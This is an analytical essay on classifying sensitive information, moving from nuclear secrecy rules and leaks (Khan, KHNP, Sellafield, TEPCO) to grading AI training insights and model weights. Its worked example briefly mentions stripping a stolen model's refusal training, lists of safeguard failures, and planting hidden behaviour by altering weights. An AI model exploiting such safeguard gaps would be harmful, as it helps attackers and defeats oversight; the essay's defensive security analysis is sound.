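The reviewers blamed the born-secret rule for encouraging overclassification. They thought it made sense in 1954, when nobody knew where nuclear research would lead, but that four decades later officials had detailed guides and could decide what to classify. The reviewers proposed changing "all data concerning" the three subjects to "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy concerning" them. They also wanted to allow released topics to be reclassified, because they thought officials would declassify more boldly if they could correct a mistake.

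The review is good evidence that cleared experts found too much secrecy. Comparing 62 topics with 137 does not show how much, because a topic may cover one number or thousands of documents. Outsiders also cannot check many of the judgements because the arguments behind them are classified.

### What followed

In 1998, according to Quist, the Department of Energy issued its first formal regulations on classifying Restricted Data. Under these regulations, officials presume that information in 14 areas is unclassified and that information in six others is classified, unless specific criteria show otherwise. They also should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. Quist questions whether the Atomic Energy Act allows that discretion, since Congress itself made the data secret. Officials may also classify new information in a subject they have already declassified,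 provided the new information has not spread widely.

Congress did not make the main change the reviewers wanted, and the statutory definition still begins with "all data". It also kept the Formerly Restricted Data category, which they had hoped to abolish. In 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for power to move some of those data back into the stricter Restricted Data category, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*. Chu argued that some weapon design information had too little protection. The federation wanted to abolish Formerly Restricted Data and thought the new power might make the department less opposed to that.

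In 2013, Congress allowed the Departments of Energy and Defense to jointly return weapon design information to the Restricted Data category. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, they can do this if the reason for moving the information out of that category has weakened and national security would benefit. The power applies only to data that are still classified, so officials cannot use it to reclassify what they have already made public.

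### Should the subject or the harm come first?

The best argument for classifying information by subject is that protection begins before anyone has assessed the harm. The IAEA's 2025 draft leaves a gap in protection before the first assessment, when an author may already have emailed notes to colleagues or submitted a paper. Classifying by subject closes that gap, which is part of its appeal to people who propose applying the Atomic Energy Act's approach to AI.

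A discoverer may also be a poor judge of the harm a finding could do. Someone who measures how carbon absorbs neutrons may not know that a rival's choice of reactor depends on the result. Recognising that a paper concerns nuclear fission is usually easier than predicting what an unknown adversary could do with it.

But a rule that classifies information regardless of harm will cover harmless facts, and the American review shows how long those facts can stay secret. Such a rule also restricts people who have never had access to a secret. Even if a government punishes its own citizens for publishing a fact of nature, foreign scientists can still discover it. Private researchers may not know that they have created Restricted Data, because the more detailed guidance on what counts can itself be classified.

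A subject rule is therefore easiest to justify in a young field, where nobody can yet tell which results are dangerous, and becomes harder to justify as experts learn to distinguish them. The Atomic Energy Act does not account for this change because it has no expiry date. Congress could have required officials to justify each subject's secrecy again every few years, and let it lapse unless someone could still explain the danger.

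Breit's committee had already combined the two approaches in 1940. It selected papers for review by subject, then restricted the circulation of those likely to be useful to an enemy. This protected new results while they were being assessed, without making the whole field permanently secret. But the system depended on cooperation. Around the time the Princeton physicist Louis Turner agreed to withhold a paper on making plutonium, *Physical Review* published work from Berkeley that contained a clue to the same idea, and angry British scientists had their embassy protest. A Soviet physicist later noticed that American journals were printing few articles on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

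## What have leaks and thefts of nuclear information shown?

States can classify information by subject, by potential harm or from a list, but any scheme works only if people follow it. Official inquiries, prosecutors and regulators have described four breaches in enough detail to show where people failed to follow the rules. A fifth, the theft of files from a South Korean contractor, is known from a lawmaker's account. Only one of the five, the loss of European centrifuge designs in the 1970s, is known to have helped a state develop nuclear weapons.

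### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop the technology together through a company, Urenco, with a plant in the Dutch town of Almelo. Two years later FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for the Dutch partner, hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist.

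The Dutch security service ran only a simple administrative check on Khan because the Ministry of Economic Affairs had rated his job as low-sensitivity, the interior minister told a committee of the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten*, 1979). Khan was supposed to study metals without seeing vital information about the centrifuges. But in the autumn of 1974 he spent about two weeks translating documents inside the Almelo plant. The documents described the more advanced German centrifuges, and nobody supervised him, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). That September he had written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services.

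Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file on the Khan affair, gives two conflicting accounts of his clearance. In one, Khan was cleared only up to "restricted" and was given secret documents because of a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared up to "secret".

Either way, the partners' rules also required a joint committee of the three governments to agree before a citizen of a fourth country, such as Khan, could see confidential information. Norman Lamont, then a junior British energy minister, told parliament that nobody had asked the committee about Khan (Hansard, 1979).

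Khan also learned a great deal at FDO itself. A secret government report from July 1979, obtained by the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, concluded that he could have gathered everything the laboratory knew about centrifuges. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005) says that when FDO needed English versions of some reports on how to manufacture parts, Khan volunteered his wife as translator and took the reports home. They carried markings up to "confidential". In mid-1975, he asked a company photographer named Veerman to come to his house and photograph centrifuge drawings, according to a Dutch government review in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications.

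FDO took Khan off the centrifuge work in 1975, and he left for Pakistan soon afterwards. From there he asked former colleagues for more details, and he could still travel to the Netherlands until 1979. The treaty required the Dutch authorities to report the breach to the joint committee, but Lamont said they did so only long afterwards. In the meantime, Pakistan bought 6,200 steel tubes and a supply of inverters, electrical devices that can drive centrifuges. Britain began to control exports of suitable inverters in November 1978. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had called the debate, argued that an earlier warning might have brought earlier controls. This is plausible, because even after information is lost, reporting the theft gives other governments a chance to block sales of equipment the thief still needs.

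The prosecution also failed. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because officials had sent the summons to the wrong address. When the Tweede Kamer debated the affair in January 2006, members complained that the criminal file had since disappeared. One said that Veerman had repeatedly warned FDO's managers about Khan and that they had not listened.

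### The Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power release

In December 2014 someone posing as the leader of an anti-nuclear group published documents from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-run company that operates South Korea's reactors. They included reactor manuals, personal details of about 10,000 workers, and a technical document on the Candu, the type of reactor used at the Wolsong plant. The Candu's vendor saw no threat to Wolsong from the publication, according to World Nuclear News' *Activists hack KHNP's computer systems*.

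KHNP said the material was neither classified nor critical. The company had reason to play down the theft, but prosecutors came to a similar view. In interim findings that The Korea Herald reported in March 2015, they counted 94 stolen items and described most of them as training material. The thieves had taken the documents from email accounts and online groups that current and former staff used, without breaking into the company's own network. Prosecutors blamed North Korean hackers, citing similarities with earlier attacks, according to 38 North's *Revisiting the 2014 Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power Hack* (2024).

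Document registers and computer security levels do little to protect a file in a retired engineer's mailbox. The IAEA advises employers to collect files from people who leave, but if KHNP never treated its training material as sensitive, it may have had no rule requiring anyone to return it.

The leak caused considerable alarm, although the documents were ordinary. South Korea's president ordered inspections of safety systems at all national infrastructure sites. KHNP promised to hire more security specialists and form an oversight committee (Cho, 2014, *Low-risk 'worm' removed at hacked South Korea nuclear operator*). The authorities found no harmful virus in the reactor controls, but found that low-risk malicious software had been removed from devices connected to some control systems.

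Prosecutors thought the hackers wanted to cause social unrest. A batch of plant documents can frighten people when the person publishing them is also making threats. An assessor who asks only how a training manual could help a saboteur will usually be right to give it a low classification, but will not account for that fear.

### A theft from a contractor

Hackers, again thought to be North Korean, later took about 720,000 files from one of KHNP's partner companies, including data related to nuclear plants. The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers breach South Korean nuclear power partner, leak sensitive data* attributes the figure to Choi Min-hee, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science and communications. The hackers attacked the firm in September 2020 and again in a later year.

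Choi's account leaves out how KHNP had classified the files and which protections the firm lacked. The number of files is a poor measure of the harm, since most of them could be invoices. The second theft is more worrying, because the firm had either not noticed the first one or not done enough in response. The IAEA advises operators to inspect their contractors regularly, but there is no public record of whether KHNP inspected this one.

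### The Sellafield prosecution

Sellafield, in north-west England, holds the world's largest stock of plutonium. In June 2024 its state-owned operator, Sellafield Ltd, pleaded guilty to three offences in the first prosecution under Britain's Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003. The charges are set out in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024). Each one concerned a failure to follow the security plan that the regulator had approved for the site:

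- By March 2023, the company had not adequately protected Sensitive Nuclear Information on its computer network.
- By March 2021, it had not arranged annual checks by an authorised tester on its operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.
- By March 2022, it had not arranged the same checks on its ordinary information technology.

In October 2024 a judge fined Sellafield £332,500 for cybersecurity failings and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in costs. He put the company's culpability at the high end of "medium" and blamed the failings on a shortage of qualified staff across the industry. But Martin reports in *Sellafield, UK’s largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* that the company had also assured the regulator that it had done the annual checks. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported that 75% of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack.

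The regulator had no evidence that anyone had exploited these weaknesses, and both Sellafield and the government denied a newspaper report that hackers linked to Russia and China had got in. IENE's *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks* (2024), a reprint of a Financial Times article, reports that the court heard about a subcontractor who emailed himself 4,000 documents in April 2022, 13 of them marked "official sensitive", without setting off an alarm. Sellafield said that most of the files were personal and that no sensitive information was lost. Even if that is true, Sellafield may have missed other transfers, which makes it harder to be sure that nothing was lost.

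The regulator described the loss of the computer systems in more detail than any other danger. In 2023 an inspector noted that ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, could interrupt work on the site's most hazardous waste, and that restoring normal computer operations might take up to 18 months. The company's lawyer told the court that an attacker who took over the systems could not cause a catastrophe. Both statements can be true, because a long delay in clearing old waste ponds would leave a hazard in place without causing a sudden release of radiation.

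The law sets no upper limit on the fine. The judge reduced the fine because the company had pleaded guilty and depends on public money. Fining a state-owned company mostly moves money from one part of the government to another, so the publicity was probably the stronger penalty. By the time of sentencing, the regulator was reporting improvements at the company under new leadership.

### Copies and shared folders at TEPCO

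In November 2025 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority announced that a Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) employee had mishandled confidential documents about counterterrorism measures at the company's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, Japan's largest nuclear power station. In 2020, while working at head office, the employee took the documents from storage without following the required procedure, copied them and kept the copies in a locked desk, according to Jiji Press's *Classified Documents Mishandled at TEPCO N-Plant* (2025).

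In its full report in February 2026, the authority found that the employee had also photographed confidential documents with a smartphone and emailed a summary to 16 colleagues, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Employee Improperly Shared Confidential N-Plant Documents*. The authority had found no leak outside the company, and the employee seems to have acted for convenience rather than to spy.

The authority gave the case the lowest of its four severity ratings. Investors took it more seriously because the plant was close to approval to restart. China Daily (2025) reported that TEPCO's shares fell by as much as 10%. On the same day, TEPCO (2025) disclosed an apparently separate finding about how the plant had handled secret information in 2017, which also received the lowest rating.

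In July 2026 the authority reported a similar problem at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. Several departments had put confidential anti-terrorism files in shared computer folders, where staff without permission could open them. The authority had found no leak and said the earlier employee was not involved, according to 张 (2026), in *日本福岛核电站反恐机密信息管理有漏洞*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency. TEPCO had submitted a plan in April to prevent further lapses. It included extra locks on the rooms where TEPCO keeps documents, which would not protect files in shared folders.

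The IAEA advises regulators to look for trends across incidents, because rating the severity of each violation separately can hide a pattern. Three minor findings at one company within a year, for example, suggest a wider problem with how its staff treat secret documents.

The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa case is also a reason for the IAEA to restore the "need to hold" rule, which it dropped from its 2025 draft. Even if the employee was entitled to read the documents, that did not justify keeping private copies in a desk for years.

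### Inadequate rules and broken rules

In most of these cases the organisation already had a rule that would have prevented at least part of the loss. The gaps in the right-hand column below are partly a matter of judgement:

| Case | Rules that people broke | Gaps in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Khan | Get the joint committee's approval; report the breach to partners | Clearance counted as enough for access; supplier knowledge was hard to classify |
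| KHNP | None made public | Training material in accounts outside the company's control |
| KHNP's contractor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sellafield | Protect sensitive information; arrange annual tests | The company could report tests that had not taken place |
| TEPCO | Follow the removal procedure; keep files in approved places | Copying and sharing were technically easy |

After the Khan affair, the joint committee concluded that its security rules were "in principle adequate" and decided to monitor compliance more closely. The committee's three governments had written those rules, so they were not neutral judges of them. The British file suggests there was a gap. Officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could see information useful for making weapons, but the vetting system had not been designed to stop the spread of nuclear technology. They may not have regarded Pakistan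 as a risk at the time.

Responsibility was also divided between the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which was in charge of protecting the centrifuge project, and the security service, which was responsible only for the quality of its checks. The service had vetted Khan for a job with little access to secrets, and apparently nobody asked for a new check when his employer gave him different work. The IAEA's advice to tie each permission to a task, and to withdraw it when the task changes, is meant to prevent this kind of problem.

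Breaking the rules often made work easier. FDO got its translations quickly, and the TEPCO employee's colleagues got a summary without going to the document store. Sellafield avoided tests that required scarce specialists. More training may help, but measures that don't rely on an employee's patience, such as software that blocks copying or an inspector who asks to see the test results, are likely to help more.

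A rule is bad if staff can follow it only by neglecting their work, even if it looks adequate on paper. If several departments put secret files in shared folders, the approved storage was probably awkward to use. Managers can also too easily defend the rules and blame staff for ignoring them.

### Which losses had lasting effects?

Khan's knowledge gave Pakistan a lasting capability. In its public report of 1980, the Dutch government said its investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed them on. But they found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and had saved considerable time in building a pilot enrichment plant, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*.

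The value of stolen nuclear information is probably best measured by the time it saves. An American study from before the theft found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need foreign help to do it quickly. The study appears in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, which also reports that Pakistan used the stolen technology and later assisted Iran's programme. Khan admitted in 2004 that he had sold enrichment technology abroad. Iran and Libya have acknowledged dealing with his network, while North Korea denies it, according to *The A.Q. Khan network*, published by the Norwegian defence research institute FFI.

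The information kept its value because a good centrifuge design still works decades later, and the Urenco partners could not disable machines that others built from theirs. Khan also took practical knowledge as well as drawings. Dalyell told parliament that the physics of a nuclear explosion was widely understood by 1979, and that Khan's value to Pakistan lay in practical metallurgy and engineering. He thought Khan's knowledge of which companies sold the necessary parts might have mattered most. Much of this knowledge came from doing the job, and it is hard to protect by locking up documents.

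KHNP lost money and public trust over the 2014 release, but the release is not known to have given any state a nuclear capability. Sellafield paid about £386,000 in fines and costs, plus whatever it spent on repairs. TEPCO's lapses embarrassed the company as it was trying to show it could be trusted to run reactors again. The harm from the theft of the contractor's 720,000 files is unknown.

### Do the practices work?

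No published study appears to compare breaches at sites that follow the IAEA's guidance with breaches at sites that do not. Such a study would be difficult to do well because serious thefts are rare, operators keep their security arrangements secret, and sites face different adversaries. A site that monitors its network carefully will also discover more incidents, so it could look worse in the statistics than a site that does not.

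Successful protection usually leaves no record. If a spy gives up because a document is kept in a supervised room, there is no theft to record. The American carbon measurement of 1940 is a rare exception, because historians could later compare what the Americans withheld with what the Germans got wrong.

Many failures also stay hidden. The Dutch government released the full 1979 report on Khan only on 22 December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*. The version given to parliament in 1980 did not mention the 4M, the most modern centrifuge at the time of the inquiry, even though Khan might have obtained the technology, according to the secret report. The parliamentary committee had already objected that the government was asking officials to investigate other officials' mistakes. In South Korea, there were signs that the Korea Atomic Energy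 Research Institute had tried to conceal a breach of its systems, according to Na's *Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute Breached by North Korean Reconnaissance Bureau Hackers*.

The known cases therefore come mainly from countries where regulators publish findings and journalists can pursue them. They show how protection fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. They also provide more evidence about compliance than about consequences. The Electrabel audit, for example, found that rules had been broken but did not establish whether any information was lost as a result.

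Individual cases support some narrower conclusions. If FDO had asked the joint committee for approval and the committee had refused, Khan would not have spent two weeks with the German designs. But a refusal would not have stopped him from learning about metals in his ordinary job. To prevent that, his employer would have had to divide the work differently or hire someone else.

Regulators could produce better evidence than outsiders because they hold inspection results and incident reports for many sites over many years. They could check whether incidents became less frequent or less serious after a site adopted a particular measure, and publish the totals without naming the sites.

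## Can AI research, training recipes and model weights be classified in the same way?

The IAEA's method has two main steps: identifying sensitive information and grading it by harm. The first is easier to apply to AI than the second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, describes in detail the know-how that AI developers might want to protect, but takes no position on which of it deserves protection.

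### What RAND counts as an insight

In RAND's definition, an algorithmic insight is a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar desirable features. There are three categories:

- **Training insights** improve a model before or during its main training. Examples are a new architecture, a better way to clean data, and a scaling law, which predicts how performance rises with a model's size, data and computing power.
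- **Post-training insights** improve a model afterwards, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards answers that people prefer.
- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. Examples are storing its weights at lower precision and prompting it to reason step by step.

The definition covers training recipes and much unpublished research. It excludes raw datasets, general knowledge that is already public, and model weights, for which RAND has a separate framework. It still covers a company's unpublished way of implementing a public idea.

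Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect, and two more that affect its value to a thief:

| Property | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much would a thief have to copy or remember? | A sentence about a prompt, or tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | How many people need it for their work? | A small research team, or most of the engineers |
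| Medium | Where does it exist? | Code, slides, design documents, memory |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | Users can see that a model reasons before answering, but a subtle training method may leave no trace |
| Transferability | Does it work for other models, tasks and hardware? | A general training method, or a fix for one system |
| Shelf life | How long before it is obsolete or others find it? | Weeks for some insights, years for others |

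A developer can use these questions much as a nuclear operator uses the IAEA's distinction between information and information objects. The same training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its inventors' memories, but the developer can label only the code and the document.

An insight's size is a poor guide to its value. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture of most large language models, is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call. A developer that protected only its largest files and longest documents could therefore leave its most valuable ideas exposed.

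RAND based much of its analysis on the judgements of 20 experts. Most were security specialists, and only one was listed under AI research and one under AI safety. They were a reasonable group to ask how insights leak, but ranking insights by the harm they could do would require a different group.

### Who could use what they stole?

Someone who steals a weights file can run the model immediately, given suitable hardware, and can retrain it for other purposes. A research insight has to be applied before it is useful, but it can improve many generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival who had obtained RLHF before its inventors published it would have had no finished model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

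That rival would still have needed computing power, data and skilled staff. A thief without them could sell the insight to someone better equipped. Similarly, Pakistan had to buy thousands of steel tubes before it could use what Khan had learned. A stolen weights file is more like a finished centrifuge that the thief can copy for almost nothing. Research insights and weights also overlap, because weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

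The Chinese developer DeepSeek partly made up for scarce hardware with techniques that saved a great deal of computing power. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of a model that competed with leading American ones. But that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A small group that stole DeepSeek's techniques therefore could not have repeated the result.

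Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much such techniques matter across the industry. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and split each one's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning into parts:

score = constant + computing power + release period + developer + remainder

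The release period captures progress that the whole field shares, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage over others. Because the score is on a log-odds scale and computing power is on a logarithmic one, the researchers can express every advantage as the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain.

Computing power explained 80–90% of performance among the best models. The top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power in training as the top model at the start, while shared progress contributed a factor of only 7.5. Technique mattered far more among smaller models, and some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. The computing power that major developers needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

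A company that wants the world's best model would therefore gain relatively little from a stolen recipe unless it also had enormous computing power. But a group that wants help with an attack only needs a model good enough for that purpose, so a recipe that makes small models more capable could be very useful to it.

The study is only a rough guide to the value of secrets. Its developer term includes good datasets, skilled engineering and learning from stronger models, as well as secret techniques. Efficiency also varied 41-fold between models from the same developer, even after the researchers allowed for release dates, so a company's methods do not work equally well every time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some improvements help most when a developer already has a lot of computing power, so an assessor would have to ask who could use each insight.

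### How soon would others find it?

The American review of the 1990s found that secrecy works best for human decisions, such as shipping dates. Most AI know-how is easier to rediscover than such decisions. A scaling law resembles a fact of nature, and a training recipe resembles a method of separating isotopes. Nobody will arrive at exactly the same weights by chance, but a rival can train a model that does the same things.

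Rivals have found some important insights independently. Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws show how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months.

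Shlegeris, a safety researcher outside the large companies, guesses that for a well-connected outsider who wants to make AI safer, access to one company's private information is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. A thief who wanted to build a model would value different information, such as the exact mixture of training data.

Finished models can also lose their lead quickly. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* describes how the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Many people on social media called GLM-5 a cheaper alternative to Opus, but their posts are weaker evidence than a careful comparison of the two models' capabilities.

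RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of how much time an efficiency insight saves. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If an insight reduces the requirement from A to B, it is worth this many months of ordinary progress:

months saved = 8 × log₂(A ÷ B)

An insight that halves the requirement saves eight months, a recipe that cuts it to a third saves nearly 13 months, and a trick that cuts it by 5% saves less than three weeks. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain over less than two years, which suggests a similar pace.

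The formula assumes that the thief could keep up with the field without the theft. That depends on developers continuing to share ideas, and some may stop. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* concludes that secret innovations could slow developers who are behind, but that those developers would still catch up in the long run if some progress remained shared.

Other secrets may last longer. When a company controls the relevant data, its methods are harder to reverse-engineer and others are less likely to invent them independently, according to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026). Shlegeris also expects insiders' advantage to grow if one company uses AI to speed up its own research and pulls ahead, because that company would be under less pressure to release its models.

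Most of these estimates are far shorter than the decades for which a centrifuge design stays useful. Sytsma (2026) similarly concludes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls and related tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Secrecy is therefore most valuable when someone uses the delay, for example to repair a weakness before attackers find it.

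### Grading five invented items

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that could help a small group carry out a deadly cyberattack. Two safeguards prevent this: training that makes the model refuse such requests, and software that watches for misuse. The government has adopted the IAEA's three levels and defined the harm for each:

- **Secret** information could allow a group that could not otherwise do so to mount an attack that kills many people.
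- **Confidential** information could make such an attack considerably easier or bring it considerably closer.
- **Restricted** information could give an attacker modest help.

The developer has to grade five items. The estimates in this table are invented, but they draw on the evidence above:

| Item | What it offers an adversary | Who could use it | How soon others would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
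| Weights file | The model without its safeguards | Any group with enough hardware to run it | Never the same file, but an equivalent model within a year |
| Full training recipe | A way to train such a model with a third of the usual computing power | A few states and large companies | Parts within months, the whole in about a year |
| One-line training trick | A 5% saving on training | Anyone who trains models | Within weeks |
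| Result on a dangerous capability | A method that gets the model to plan an attack | Anyone who can get past the safeguards | Within months |
| List of known safeguard failures | Ways to get past the safeguards | Anyone with an account | Within days for the simplest |

**The weights file** is Secret because a thief can remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and run it without the developer's monitoring. The developer can't withdraw a stolen copy. The file should stay Secret until anyone can download an equally capable model that has no safeguards. After that, secrecy would do little for safety, though it would still protect the company's income.

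**The full recipe** is Confidential. It could save a hostile state more than a year, but few adversaries could use it, and they would still have to train the model. This grade could be challenged because the IAEA bases protection on the worst that anyone could do with the information, so one capable state might be enough to justify a higher grade. When assessing its adversaries, the government would have to determine whether such a state exists and what it lacks.

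**The training trick** gets no grade because it saves too little time to matter to the public, although the company may still want to keep it from competitors. A one-line trick that cut training costs by 90% would need a much higher grade.

**The dangerous-capability result** contains two pieces of information. The fact that the model can help plan an attack should usually be open, because the public, regulators and other developers need to know about the danger. The method is Confidential, because it would save an attacker a lot of work. The IAEA similarly separates the existence of a response plan from its contents.

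**The list of safeguard failures** is Secret until the developer fixes them. It would help people with no special hardware or training, though the developer might catch them and close their accounts. Similarly, the IAEA's draft includes unfixed vulnerabilities found by an audit in the information that could help an attacker plan theft or sabotage.

Repairing one model may not be enough to lower the list's grade, because other developers' models could have the same weaknesses. StJohn-Green gives the similar example of a flaw that one nuclear operator has fixed and others have not. The developer should warn the other companies privately before publishing the details.

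So far, the grades consider only disclosure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also deal chiefly with confidentiality, because their main concern is that someone could copy or build on a leading developer's work. The IAEA's 2025 draft asks about alteration and loss of access as well:

| Item | Disclosure | Alteration | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | Secret | Secret | None |
| Full training recipe | Confidential | Confidential | None |
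| One-line training trick | None | None | None |
| Dangerous-capability result | None for the finding, Confidential for the method | Secret | Restricted |
| List of safeguard failures | Secret | Confidential | Restricted |

Someone who altered the weights could give the model a hidden behaviour that affected every user. An altered recipe could introduce a flaw into the next model, though tests might catch it. The capability result gets its highest grade for alteration, because a false "safe" result could persuade managers to release the model without adequate safeguards. Deleting an entry from the list of failures would leave a weakness unrepaired. Losing the weights would cost the company a great deal of money, but an outage would not help anyone mount an attack.

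### What the nuclear method catches

A developer that relied on RAND's definition alone would leave the list of safeguard failures out of its inventory, because the list does not help improve an AI system. It would also leave out most test results on dangerous capabilities, although a new method of drawing out a model's abilities might count as an insight. These omissions reflect the definition's intended scope, which is the know-how for building better AI. The IAEA's definition of sensitive information is a better basis for a full inventory because it starts from possible harm.

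Considering an item's value to adversaries also changes which items take priority. In the example, the recipe could save hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, while the list of failures has little obvious market value. The list still gets the higher grade for disclosure because far more people could use it to cause harm.

The IAEA's advice on combinations also applies. An attacker could learn what to ask the model from the capability result, and how to get an answer from the list of failures. Anyone who held both would have most of what they needed, so the developer should treat the pair as Secret even after it has repaired some of the failures. By the formula above, 20 independent training tricks that each save 5% would together save about a year, so a developer that grades each trick separately could give away a recipe without releasing a graded document.

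### No agreed scale of harm

The example works only because an imaginary government defined the harm for each level. A nuclear authority can define "grave damage" by the size of a radioactive release, but AI developers and governments have not agreed on a comparable measure.

General improvements are the hardest to grade because the IAEA's approach depends on knowing which function the information supports. The list of safeguard failures relates to one clear function, stopping the model from helping attackers. A cheaper training method supports everything later models do, from medical research to cyberattacks. A government that feared a rival state's progress might grade the method Secret, while one that wanted more people to benefit from AI might encourage publication.

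RAND leaves this question open. It calls the effect on society of spreading such improvements highly contested, and does not try to estimate the harm from any particular theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it, so two developers could follow their advice carefully and still treat the same discovery in opposite ways.

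One solution would be to grade only information with a clear link to a dangerous capability. RAND suggests a similar boundary as one way for a company to divide up its research. This approach would leave out general efficiency gains, which can put a dangerous capability within reach of people with less computing power. It is still the better place to start, because assessors could explain what each grade was meant to prevent, which would make the grades easier to defend.

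### When the commercial secret is also the dangerous one

The IAEA's exclusion of purely commercial information is hard to apply to a training recipe. Because it lowers the cost of building a powerful model, the recipe is both valuable to competitors and dangerous if obtained by people who would misuse the model.

Under existing trade secret law, information qualifies for protection only if it is not generally known, has economic value to its holder because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable precautions, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Public harm is not a criterion, so a harmless customer list could easily qualify, while a dangerous test result that earns the company nothing might not.

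Trade secret law also excludes information that outsiders can easily work out. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* reports that courts will soon have to decide how AI changes what counts as "readily ascertainable". If AI tools help competitors reconstruct a method quickly, its owner could lose legal protection, even if the method could still help an attacker.

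For companies that want protection against organised criminals and insiders, RAND proposes labels such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", based on both competitive impact and security risk. A single set of labels is simple to use, but a reader cannot tell whether a document is "highly restricted" because it could help attackers or because it could help a competitor. Staff might then hesitate to share a safety warning, or assume that every label is there to protect company profits.

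Separate marks would avoid this confusion. A recipe could be marked "company confidential" for its commercial value and given a security mark of Confidential for its potential harm. If a rival published the same method, the developer could remove both marks. If a model's safety tests showed that the danger was smaller than expected, the developer could remove the security mark and keep the commercial one.

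### What is already public

The examples of insights that RAND describes in detail are all published, including the transformer, RLHF and the Chinchilla scaling laws. RAND was unlikely to publish secret ones, but its examples show that much of the research underlying modern AI is already public, so classifying these papers now would achieve very little.

The remaining secrets are largely about which techniques developers combine to put public ideas into practice, in what order and with which settings. They also include knowledge of what does not work, which RAND's researchers recognised as part of the value of an insight. A list of failed experiments could save a rival months of wasted effort. Companies have little reason to publish such lists, so this knowledge could stay secret for longer than a successful technique that users can see in a product.

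## Can model weights be protected as nuclear computer systems are?

The weights file is the easiest of an AI developer's secrets to guard like a nuclear asset. A researcher can memorise a training trick but not a file of several terabytes, and the developer can find out which machines hold the file. Much of the current vocabulary for protecting weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal a model.

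### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attacks into five capacities, each of which includes everything the weaker ones can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the same definitions for research insights:

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
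| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with knowledge years ahead of the public's | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

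The budgets cover a single operation and exclude the tools and access an attacker already has. A state may have spent decades building these and can reuse them, so it can get the same result for far less money than a newcomer. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 capacity 4 operations a year.

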